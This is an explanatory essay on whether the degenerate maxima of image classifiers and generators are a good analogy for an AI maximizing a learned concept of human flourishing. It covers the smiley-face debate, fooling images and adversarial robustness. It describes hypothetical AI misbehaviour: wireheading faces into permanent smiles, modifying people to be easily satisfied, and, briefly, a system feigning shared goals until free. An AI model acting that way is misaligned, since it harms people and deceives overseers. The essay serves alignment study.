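# Image classifiers and world-model concepts as analogies for AI values

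## The question, and where the comparison with image classifiers comes from

An image classifier is a program that has learned from labeled examples to sort pictures into kinds, such as cats and cars. It gives each picture a score for every label. Researchers can also start from random pixels and adjust them step by step to make the "cat" score as high as they can. The resulting picture often doesn't look like a cat. In arguments about advanced AI, people cite such pictures as evidence about how a powerful system would reshape the world if it valued something it had learned from examples.

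Suppose an AI has learned from a large amount of text and video what people mean by "human flourishing", and it gives that concept some weight in its choices, though perhaps only a little. Suppose also that it can rearrange much of the world. If the AI gives the concept a lot of weight, it will look for the arrangement that scores best on it. If it has other uses for most of its resources, it will look for the arrangement that meets the concept's conditions with the fewest resources. Would either arrangement contain real people living well, or would it resemble human lives only about as much as the odd picture resembles a cat?

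If they would contain such people, an AI that cared only slightly about humans might still leave them a decent future. If not, even an AI that had learned the right concept and cared about it deeply could leave a world with nobody in it.

### Classifiers, world models, concepts and maximization

A perceptual classifier is a model that takes raw input, such as pixels or sound, and returns a score for each label. In training, people supply inputs with the correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the scores agree with the labels. The classifier computes its scores from the input alone, and it applies the same arithmetic to a photograph of a cat as to a pattern of pixels that no camera took.

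A world model, by contrast, is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from the system's own actions. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives an example in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen. He can't hear them, so he takes them to be resting, and he judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases these judgments on a mental model built from earlier observations.

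Hibbard proposed the same arrangement for artificial agents. The agent works out which program most probably generated its history of actions and observations, and then computes utility (a number for how good things are) from the internal states of that program. In the simplest case the agent's goal depends on a single yes-or-no state s, such as "the dogs are content", and the utility of a history h comes to

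u(h) = P(s is true | h) × u(true) + P(s is false | h) × u(false)

where P is the probability that the learned model gives to each possibility. The observations count only as evidence about s.

A world-model concept is an internal variable, such as "dog" or "person", that a world model uses to predict many different observations. "Dog" helps predict barking, an empty bowl and mud on the floor. A classifier's "dog" score sums up one picture and isn't used to predict anything else.

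Maximization means picking the highest-scoring option within reach. It demands much more of a concept than recognition does. A system that recognizes cats only has to handle the pictures it is given, and most of those resemble the ones it trained on. Maximizing involves searching through options nobody has ever seen, so the system may select an input that is scored wrongly, even if such errors affect only one input in a trillion. A degenerate maximum is a top-scoring input that people would not count as a good case, or as a case at all.

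### Smiles and smiley-faces

The comparison grew out of a proposal about happiness in Hibbard's (2001) *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. Hibbard argued that laws for robots would always leave loopholes, and that designers should give machines emotions to guide their learning. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behavior had led to it. Machines could also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too. Hibbard also recognized that if a machine maximized average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people would raise its score.

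Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the problem was more fundamental. In May 2003 he objected on a mailing list that a euphoric drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the design would seem to work while the machine lacked the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that this described a stimulus-response loop and had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, has a model of the world that would connect human happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice is a simple reward for him, yet his own model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape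 recording.

This is an early form of the reply later writers made to the classifier pictures. But Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound, and the example does not show that a machine with only the sound wired in would come to care about the person behind it.

Yudkowsky introduced the smiley-face example in a 2006 draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), where he asked whether an AI wired as Hibbard proposed would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Re: Two draft papers* that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than people do, and that tiny smiley-faces would certainly not fool it. He put this more sharply in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), objecting that the scenario requires an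 AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered this objection later in the same thread by separating discriminating from classifying. Discriminating between two pictures means finding that they differ, which only requires comparing their pixels. Classifying a picture means putting it on the "yes" or "no" side of a line, and the picture doesn't determine where that line goes. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a toy training set that has a few smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Years later, the machine encounters a molecular smiley-face. One rule that fits the training set groups it with the smiles, and another rule that fits equally well groups it with the cats and boats.

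A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. There are 2^(2^65,536) ways to split those images into "smile" and "not smile", and each is a candidate rule. Of the rules that fit the training data, the one a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendencies of its learning procedure.

*Magical Categories* illustrates the danger with an old story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted 100 further photographs without a mistake, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. Yudkowsky never found a source for the story and says it may not be true. In his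 first answer to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that a network the size of a galaxy, given the same photographs, could also have learned to recognize the weather, since that answer is foolish only compared with what the programmers had in mind.

This answers the charge of contradiction, since being able to tell smileys from faces does not determine which of them a system values. But much of the argument's force comes from how thin the training data are, with only a hundred photographs in which the weather and the tanks are confounded. The written record of humanity is a much richer training set, and a present-day language model, if asked, will distinguish molecular smileys from happy people just as Hibbard would.

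Near its end, however, *Magical Categories* raises a further problem that better data would not solve. Suppose the machine did learn a concept covering exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had the power, it would wire human faces into permanent smiles and keep making copies of them. The machine would misclassify nothing, since every one of those faces would be a smile by Hibbard's own standard. The outcome is horrific only because of what it takes to produce as many smiles as possible.

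Hibbard (2012) later withdrew the proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, for a reason of his own. He argued that an AI that maximized people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face claim was an error but now called it moot. So by 2012 both men held that the 2001 design fails, and the failure Hibbard described doesn't require the AI to misread faces either.

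### The most cat-like cat and the faciest face

The step from smiles to optimized pictures came in a discussion of how "fragile" human values are. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that leaving a single component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. If the description left out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned this in the post *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She doubted that most futures that fit a slightly wrong description would be worthless.

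A commenter under that post thought adversarial examples, which people had already brought up, were the wrong comparison. These are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misjudges them. They show that a machine's concept and a human concept differ somewhere, but perhaps only a hostile search would ever find the place. An AI that pushes the whole world toward its own idea of the good has no adversary and goes to the extreme of that idea. The commenter therefore suggested looking at the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like. If it still looks like a cat to people, then by analogy the AI's perfect utopia would be pretty good. The commenter left the other possibility unfinished, but pointed to research on visualizing networks as a sign that the result might be bad.

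Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used computer-generated faces to question the argument that human values are fragile. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but machine learning doesn't go wrong by leaving out the nose. Her evidence was a website that shows photographs of people who don't exist, made by a generative model, which is a model trained to produce the data itself. Almost none of the faces are misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, much as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learns values from many examples should make different errors, and probably much smaller ones. Grace thought that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it might plausibly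 carry them out better than she does.

How reassuring this is depends on what "small" means. John Wentworth had commented on her earlier post that two things humans consider similar may be far apart in a network's internal representation, and vice versa, and that nobody knows how to write down the human measure of distance. Ronny Fernandez objected that people are very good at judging faces and can check a generated one at a glance, but they are not as good at judging whole worlds, so a learned standard of value could contain mistakes that looked fine to everyone who trained it.

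The most important reply for the comparison came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the new name of Yudkowsky's institute. On Twitter, he asked people to tell him when the "maximally-facelike image" looks human. He later explained that he granted that AIs can figure out what a face is, but that if you ask one for the faciest possible thing, the result isn't very face-like to a human.

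Grace and Soares were describing different operations. The website samples more or less typical faces, while Soares meant finding the image with the highest possible score. Researchers soon began to dispute which operation is the right model for an AI with values, and one of them, Alex Turner, denied that an agent has to maximize its own concepts at all.

### Three questions that the exchange runs together

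Can a system learn the concept? If it maximizes the concept, would people still accept the cases that fit it best or are easiest to produce? And does the system care about the concept or only have it?

Grace has the stronger argument about whether an AI can learn human concepts, and Soares conceded most of it. But image classifiers provide very little evidence about whether an AI will care about what those concepts describe. A network may contain an excellent concept of flourishing that plays no part in its choices. Grace herself allows for a system that understands what its trainers want and pretends to share the goal until it is free to pursue another. Soares, too, listed the problem of aiming an AI at a human concept as a separate objection.

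The optimized images bear on survival under maximization, which is the subject from here on. Success on the other two counts doesn't guarantee it. The machine with the permanent smiles, for example, has learned its concept perfectly and cares about nothing else, but it still fails on this count.

Those who doubt that the classifier pictures carry over to "person" or "flourishing" point to two differences. The first is grounding in causes. A classifier's score depends on pixels, so anything that produces the right pixels scores well. A causally grounded concept tracks what causes the appearances and what would happen if that cause changed. A mannequin may have the right face, but it will not get hungry or answer a question, and a model that uses "person" to predict such things has reason to distinguish the two. Hibbard's remark about the doll and the tape recording already relied on this difference.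 In the comments on Grace's earlier post, Rohin Shah made a related prediction that a system with touch, sound and far more images, which could also act and observe the results, would learn concepts much closer to human ones.

The second difference is training to predict. A classifier only has to separate the labels it trained on, so it can use any feature that separates them, even cloudy skies. A model that has to predict or produce the data itself loses accuracy whenever it gets wrong how many eyes a cat has or where they sit, so, the argument goes, the best cases of its concepts should be less strange. The two differences often occur together, since world models learn largely by predicting, but one can occur without the other. A model might predict appearances extremely well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened to change their cause.

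## What maximizing an image classifier's score produces, and why

To make the kind of picture Soares had in mind, researchers apply a classifier's training procedure to the picture. During training, an algorithm works out how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect the scores, and adjusts those numbers. To optimize a picture, researchers keep the network fixed, work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the scores, and adjust the pixels instead. A computer security researcher stated this as a rule in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, saying that anyone who can train a model can attack it.

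### Climbing the score in small steps

A color picture 224 pixels on a side is a list of 150,528 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Write x for this list and s(x) for the "cat" score. The search needs a starting picture, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used the average of the training images plus a little random noise. The network computes s(x) for this picture. Working back through the same computation gives the gradient ∇s(x), a list of 150,528 numbers for how fast the score would rise if each pixel value increased. The program then moves every value a little in its favorable direction,

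x ← x + η∇s(x)

where η is a small step size, and repeats the process with the new picture. Nguyen and colleagues stopped once the network's confidence in the chosen label had reached 99.99%. (Confidence is the score converted into a probability, so that the confidences for all the labels add up to 1.)

Nothing in this loop checks whether the picture looks like anything, and tiny changes to the pixel values add up. Close to any given picture, the score is roughly a sum of the pixel values weighted by w₁, w₂ and so on. If every value shifts by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), a sum with 150,528 terms inside the parentheses. A search that starts from a photograph can therefore change the label long before anyone notices a difference, which produces an adversarial example. In the talk's example, a network correctly labels a picture of a tabby cat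 with 88% confidence. After a change that people can hardly see, it labels the picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

When Nguyen and colleagues started from the average image and kept changing it to raise the classifier's score, most of the results were unrecognizable. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) had used much the same method to produce an image representative of each class, but with a penalty on large pixel values, and people could make out dog faces, fox ears and cup handles in those images. Nguyen and colleagues found that a penalty made their own images more recognizable too, but slightly lowered the classifier's confidence.

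### Unrecognizable pictures with near-certain labels

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary program instead of gradients in their main experiments. They tested AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. The program kept the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. It made random changes to one of these pictures at a time, and the changed version replaced the record for any class in which it scored higher. In some runs the program changed pixels directly, and in others it changed a small formula that computes the color at each position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

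For the digits, every run reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations, with pictures that looked nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool when pixels were changed directly. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although pictures for 45 classes reached 99%. When formulas produced the pictures, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

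People would not have guessed the labels, but once they knew a label, they could often see where it came from. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many pictures repeated one element. When the researchers removed some copies, the classifier's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had counted as extra evidence. Many pairs of fox ears would be very strange in a photograph, but the strangeness didn't lower the score.

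People had used formulas of the same kind to breed recognizable pictures on the website Picbreeder, and AlexNet often labeled those sensibly, so the formulas were not the cause. The effect also extended beyond a single network. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the pictures evolved against another network, GoogLeNet, the same label as GoogLeNet did, out of a thousand possible labels. When the program was scored on the average of three different networks, it still reached 90% confidence for 231 classes.

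The researchers also retrained the classifiers with the odd pictures as an extra class of "fooling images". For the digits, 15 rounds of this didn't help. For ImageNet, one round cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to spot pictures made by formulas, since it also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder pictures into the new class.

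Biological detectors can have strange maxima too. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran a similar evolutionary search in six monkeys, using the firing rate of neurons in the visual cortex as the score. The evolved pictures changed the firing rate significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The best evolved picture and the best natural one differed significantly in their effect in 25 experiments, and the evolved picture produced the higher firing rate in 24 of those. For one neuron that responded most to photographs of monkeys' heads and torsos, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish region with dark spots. These pictures were far from naturalistic, even though the search ran inside an image generator trained on natural photographs, which should have kept it away from pure static. The experiment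 is closer to maximizing one internal feature of a network than to maximizing its "monkey" score, because a single neuron's firing rate isn't the animal's judgment of what it sees. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

### Why a perfect classifier still has absurd maxima

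Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the trouble lay in the kind of model they had used. Both classifiers are discriminative models, which means that they learn only to tell labels apart and give the probability of the label given the input. Bayes' rule splits that probability into three parts:

log p(label | x) = log p(x | label) + log p(label) − log p(x)

The first term measures how typical x is of things with that label. The last term, which is subtracted, measures how common x is overall, so a very low p(x) can make up for x being very untypical of the class. All that matters is whether x is more probable under this label than under the others, so an input isn't penalized for being improbable overall.

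A small example shows how far this can go. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and everything in them has a single measurement x. In the "plus" class x follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1, and in the "minus" class the mean is −1 and the variance is the same. The log-odds in favor of "plus" are

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

because the squares cancel. The probability of "plus" is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). A typical member, at x = 1, gets 0.88. The absurd input x = 10 gets 0.999999998, although values near 10 are about 4 × 10^17 times rarer in the "plus" class than values near 1. It wins because the "minus" class would produce it even more rarely, by a factor of about 485 million. An input at x = 20 scores higher still. There is no best input, so a search would keep going until something stopped it.

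This classifier has made no error. If every input comes from one of the two classes, 0.999999998 is the correct probability, and a bigger network with more data would only reproduce it more exactly. The mistake is in the search, which uses the probability that an input belongs to one class rather than the other as a measure of how good an example of that class it is.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else exists. Suppose that 1% of inputs are junk, spread around zero with a standard deviation of 10. Junk is then by far the best explanation of x = 10, and the probability that it belongs to "plus" drops to about two in a quadrillion. The best input for "plus" moves to about x = 2.6, which is still a mild exaggeration, with a probability of 0.988. The extra class of fooling images was an attempt to give real networks a similar junk category. But the example specifies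 exactly how junk is distributed, and nobody can supply a real network with examples of every kind of junk picture.

Real networks also differ from ideal ones. Training lowers the average error on the inputs the network sees, and inputs that almost never appear barely affect that average. The network's scores for those rare inputs are a by-product of what it learned from other inputs. The Bayes argument therefore explains caricature well, such as the surplus fox ears, but the lack of any training on static is probably a better explanation for television static being labeled "lion".

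Even a classifier trained on plenty of data can make rare errors that a search can find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on ten million new ones. But its boundary between the classes had the wrong shape and crossed the spheres in places, so the network misclassified some points on them, though random sampling almost never lands on one.

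Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model, which also represents p(x), might be harder to fool because it could discount improbable inputs. They could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not work on such large images.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The Bayes argument is about inputs far from any photograph. Adversarial examples are very close to photographs, so they need a further explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that many of them come from real regularities in the data.

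"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, and writes the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, so that E[y · f(x)] is above zero. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an opponent makes the worst small change δ to each picture, so that E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] is above zero. Some features are useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so the classifier will rely on a faint texture that separates cats from dogs as readily as on an equally predictive pair of ears.

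To test the idea, the researchers took each picture in a training set and picked another label for it at random. They altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier gave that label, then saved the altered picture with the new label. To a person, the new collection looks mislabeled, with pictures of dogs filed under "cat". They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

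It is hard to see how the second classifier could have learned so much about real photographs from the alterations if they were meaningless quirks of the first. Some visible features might have leaked into the new collection, though, and one researcher found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment deals with this problem by giving all the pictures of one class the same wrong label, so that the visible features always point to the wrong answer. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%.

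People can see some of what image classifiers pick up. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that classifiers would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

This is more worrying for the comparison with AI values than Yudkowsky's tank story. More photographs taken in mixed weather would have fixed the tank network. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe also predict the correct label in new photographs, so training on more data of the same kind would not stop a classifier from using them.

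However, Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example arises this way, and they cite some that teach a new network nothing about real photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) note that there is still no widely accepted explanation. They propose that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than they have dimensions, by letting features share directions. A normal picture activates few features at once, so the overlap does little harm. But an attacker can slightly activate a very large number of features, whose small effects on one target feature add up. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, those with more sharing were more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the sharing. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduced sharing,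 and only indirectly.

Both explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for better concepts. If the invisible patterns are good evidence, using them can make a model more accurate. If crowding is the main cause, giving each concept more room in the network might remove much of the oddity.

### Recognizable pictures without generative training

The most common defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimizes the average error E[L(x, y)]. Adversarial training minimizes

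E[max over small δ of L(x + δ, y)]

so at each step the algorithm first looks for the small change that does the most damage and then adjusts the network to resist it. Relying on faint patterns stops paying off, because the attacker can erase or reverse them.

This also changes what the maxima look like. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a standard classifier this way and then ran plain gradient ascent on its class scores. Each search on ImageNet started from a random blur with roughly the colors and layout of the class, and took 60 steps. The resulting pictures were varied and clearly recognizable. The search had to stay within a distance of 40 from its start, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The limit was not what kept the pictures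 sensible, because they still came to resemble the target class in another run that started from photographs of other classes and allowed a distance of 300, when the largest possible is about 388.

A picture can be recognizable without being realistic. On ImageNet, the method got an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score rewards pictures that another classifier labels confidently, but Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to produce high confidence in other classifiers too. On a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones statistically, where lower is better, the method scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4.

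The classifier behind these pictures labeled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so high accuracy isn't what makes the maxima recognizable. Adversarial training also can't teach a classifier a distinction that its task doesn't require. In a documented case similar to the tank story, a robust classifier trained only to separate horses from zebras appeared to have associated "horse" with blue sky, and maximizing its "horse" score did not turn zebras into horses.

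Other evidence suggests that robust classifiers use some of the same features as people. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who altered photographs by a distance of up to 30 to change a robust classifier's label. People who saw the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on their answers.

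Changing the search can also be enough. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions and have no training in producing pictures. The score is how closely a picture matches a piece of text. Fort and Whitaker wrote the picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, and adjusted all the layers together:

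picture = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all layers, each enlarged to full size)

The tanh function only keeps the pixel values within their valid range. A change to a coarse layer affects a large area, so the change grows when the gradients across that area agree. Gradients largely cancel out in the coarse layers when they point in different directions from pixel to pixel, as they do for static. After 100 steps, the method produced coherent volcanoes, street scenes and flags.

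The layers were not enough on their own, so Fort and Whitaker also shifted the picture at random and added noise at each step. They averaged over three CLIP models, although one was enough. When they optimized plain pixels instead, they got the usual noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and the three models to plain pixels produced some structure, but the picture was still incoherent. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and there is no full theory of why the layers work so well.

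They also ran into another kind of degenerate maximum. CLIP gives high scores to pictures with the prompt's words written on them, so the search tended to spell out the prompt. To prevent this, they had to subtract a score for text in the picture. Smoothing would not remove this problem, since a sign that reads "volcano" is a natural image.

The static mostly doesn't come from the classifier itself. It disappears when researchers train the classifier differently, but it also disappears when they keep the same classifier and change the search method. A picture of static is therefore poor evidence that a network has no good concept of a cat. The exaggerated features and written words have more to do with what the score measures, because a score designed to tell labels apart rewards whatever distinguishes one label from the others.

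But the classifier would still give the strange pictures high scores under Fort and Whitaker's method. Their layers include one at full resolution, so the sum can still express any picture that ordinary ascent can reach, including static. The search just tends to find a sensible picture first. Nothing would keep a stronger search, guided only by the score, from continuing past it. If the classifier pictures are a guide to AI values, a gentle search protects us only as long as the AI keeps searching gently.

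### How robust classifiers are now

Progress on adversarial examples has been slow. According to the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 barely improved in the four years after 2020, despite some nine thousand papers on the subject. The speaker broke one defense from a top security conference by changing a single character of its test code, which cut its accuracy under attack to about 5%.

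Making a classifier robust also still lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, the ten most robust models on each test were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than the median ordinary model. On ImageNet, even in the most recent year, the average robust model was more than 13 points behind the best ordinary one.

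*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four of the strongest robust ImageNet classifiers divide images into categories where people do. These classifiers label 71% to 80% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 42% to 62% when an attacker may change each color value by up to 4/255 of its range. Tal Golan, a member of the team, had earlier worked with two other researchers to optimize the raw pixels of small pictures so that robust classifiers would disagree about them, but people often recognized nothing in the results. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched the pictures an image generator could produce. They made 1,008 on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

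On pictures made to split a classifier from one of its rivals, the four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is chance. The majority answer of other people predicted the same choices about 86% of the time. Two classifiers that always disagree can't both match a person, so the four had to average 50% by design, and the result shows only that none of them did clearly better than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So robust classifiers share a good deal with human vision, but a search can still find many pictures that people label consistently and the models get wrong.

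How humanlike a model is overall is also only weakly linked to how robust it is. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, an October 2025 workshop paper by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, compared 144 vision models on 105 benchmarks, which measure similarity to brain recordings, similarity to human behavior, or performance on difficult pictures. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 9% of the variation in robustness, and average similarity to human behavior at most 6%. Neither had a statistically significant effect under the strongest attack, which was only a quarter of the usual size. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better, especially those that measure how a model responds to texture or shape. The more robust models tended to process texture more as biological vision does. With 105 benchmarks, a few would predict robustness well by chance, but the most robust models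 did resemble one another closely across the whole set.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a disagreement between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that dates back to at least 2018. Yudkowsky expected that learned functions would keep "weird squiggles" for a powerful intelligence to find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work given a big enough network and enough data. The essay takes the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a sign that Christiano may be right. Newer results from Reznik and colleagues are less encouraging, since their models are robust to small changes but still respond differently from people to larger ones.

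A comment under the essay describes a problem that better image classifiers would not solve. To use adversarial training, people must know which changes an attacker can make and the right answer for each altered input. Both are easy when a photograph is only slightly altered, because the right answer is still the original label. If the "attacker" is an AI that can rearrange the world, nobody can list the changes it might make, and people would have to judge situations unlike any they have seen.

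## Whether training to predict removes the degenerate maxima

Image generators now produce pictures that people mistake for photographs, so researchers can test Nguyen and colleagues' idea that a generative model might be harder to fool than a classifier. The answer depends heavily on how someone uses the generator. The same generator can produce an ordinary face, a blank rectangle or a caricature, and the people who argued about Grace's faces often had different uses in mind.

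### The argument under Grace's post

A commenter called cfoster0 thought it was confused to ask a face model for the "faciest possible thing". A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Each number comes from a bell curve centered on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. cfoster0 thought "faciest" most naturally referred to this list, and posted the picture that a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA makes from it, which is a normal human face. cfoster0 also asked why the picture with the highest "face" score from a classifier should matter, since nobody uses face generators to search for it.

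Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, answered that it matters for AIs with goals. If an AI chooses states of the world by how much of some quality they have, we need to know what the state with the most of it looks like, and knowing what a probable state looks like helps little. In Gao's example, someone who wants a really good essay has no use for the most probable one, which Gao expected to be a single word, or one word repeated if you correct for length. They need a standard of quality that still works on the essay that scores highest by it. A face generator only has to reproduce the range of faces in its training data, and it can do that even if it is unreliable when someone searches hard for the face it scores highest.

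Jacob Cannell replied that good image generators don't maximize a score. Most of them are now diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. They combine a model of pictures in general with a score for the desired content. Cannell argued that a classifier alone learns the boundaries between categories but not what real pictures are like, so it doesn't contain enough information to produce a good one. He expected future AIs to plan by a similar combination.

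Gao accepted most of this description but thought it supported his own side. The combination does push toward a higher score, but it also pulls the pictures back toward typical ones, which keeps them sensible. Without that pull, they turn into nightmare images. The two agreed about how image generators behave but disagreed about whether the same restraint could work for an AI that reshapes the world.

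### Samples, modes and penalized scores

Write p(x | c) for the probability that a generative model gives to x as an example of the concept c, and s(x) for a score that something else gives to x. The commenters had three operations in mind:

- sampling: draw x at random from p(x | c)
- finding the mode, the single most probable output: choose the x with the highest p(x | c)
- maximizing with a penalty: choose the x with the highest s(x) + β log p(x)

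The number β sets how much improbability counts against an output. At β = 0 the penalty disappears, and the search produces the classifier pictures.

Penalized maximization can amount to finding a mode. Suppose the score comes from an ideal classifier, so s(x) = log p(c | x), and β = 1. By Bayes' rule, the sum log p(c | x) + log p(x) equals log p(x | c) plus a constant, so its maximum is the mode of p(x | c). Even with an excellent classifier and a sensible-looking penalty, the result is therefore only as good as that mode.

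Modes can be very unlike samples when x has many parts. If x consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), the density at a distance r from the origin is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so the mode is the origin, where every number is zero. But r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so samples typically lie about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the origin. Fewer than one in 10^20 lies closer than 25. The density at the origin is e^500, or about 10^217, times the density at a typical sample, but samples almost never fall near the origin because the space available at distance r grows as r^999, which leaves very little of it there.

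If the numbers measure how far a person is from average in 1,000 respects, the mode is a person who is exactly average in all of them. How odd that looks depends on what the numbers represent. In a face generator's latent space, they represent features such as pose, lighting and jaw shape, and average values of these produce an ordinary face. If they represent the grain and texture of a photograph, average values produce an image with no grain or texture.

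cfoster0's face is also not the most probable picture. It is the picture made from the most probable list of numbers, and a generator stretches some regions of its latent space and squeezes others, which changes the densities. A toy generator that turns a single standard normal number z into e^z makes the difference easy to see. The most probable input, 0, gives the output 1, but the density of the outputs peaks at e^(−1), about 0.37. So the experiment is good evidence that the generator's central example is a decent face, and says little about what a search over pictures would find.

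### What the most probable outputs look like

Gao's guess about the single word was close to what researchers had already found in machine translation. A translation model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of those probabilities. Each extra word lowers the product, so a search can drop any unfinished translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used such a search to find the exact mode, or most probable translation, for 2,169 English sentences translated into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was an empty translation.

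The exact modes, which are the most probable translations, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how far a translation overlaps with a human one. Beam search, the usual shortcut, keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step. It scored higher, at 30.3, because its weaker search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in open-ended writing. The language model GPT-2 was given the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A beam search that kept 32 candidates soon repeated the name of a Mexican university without end. Each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, which can keep the search in a loop. With 64 or more candidates, the most probable continuation the search found was to stop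 at once.
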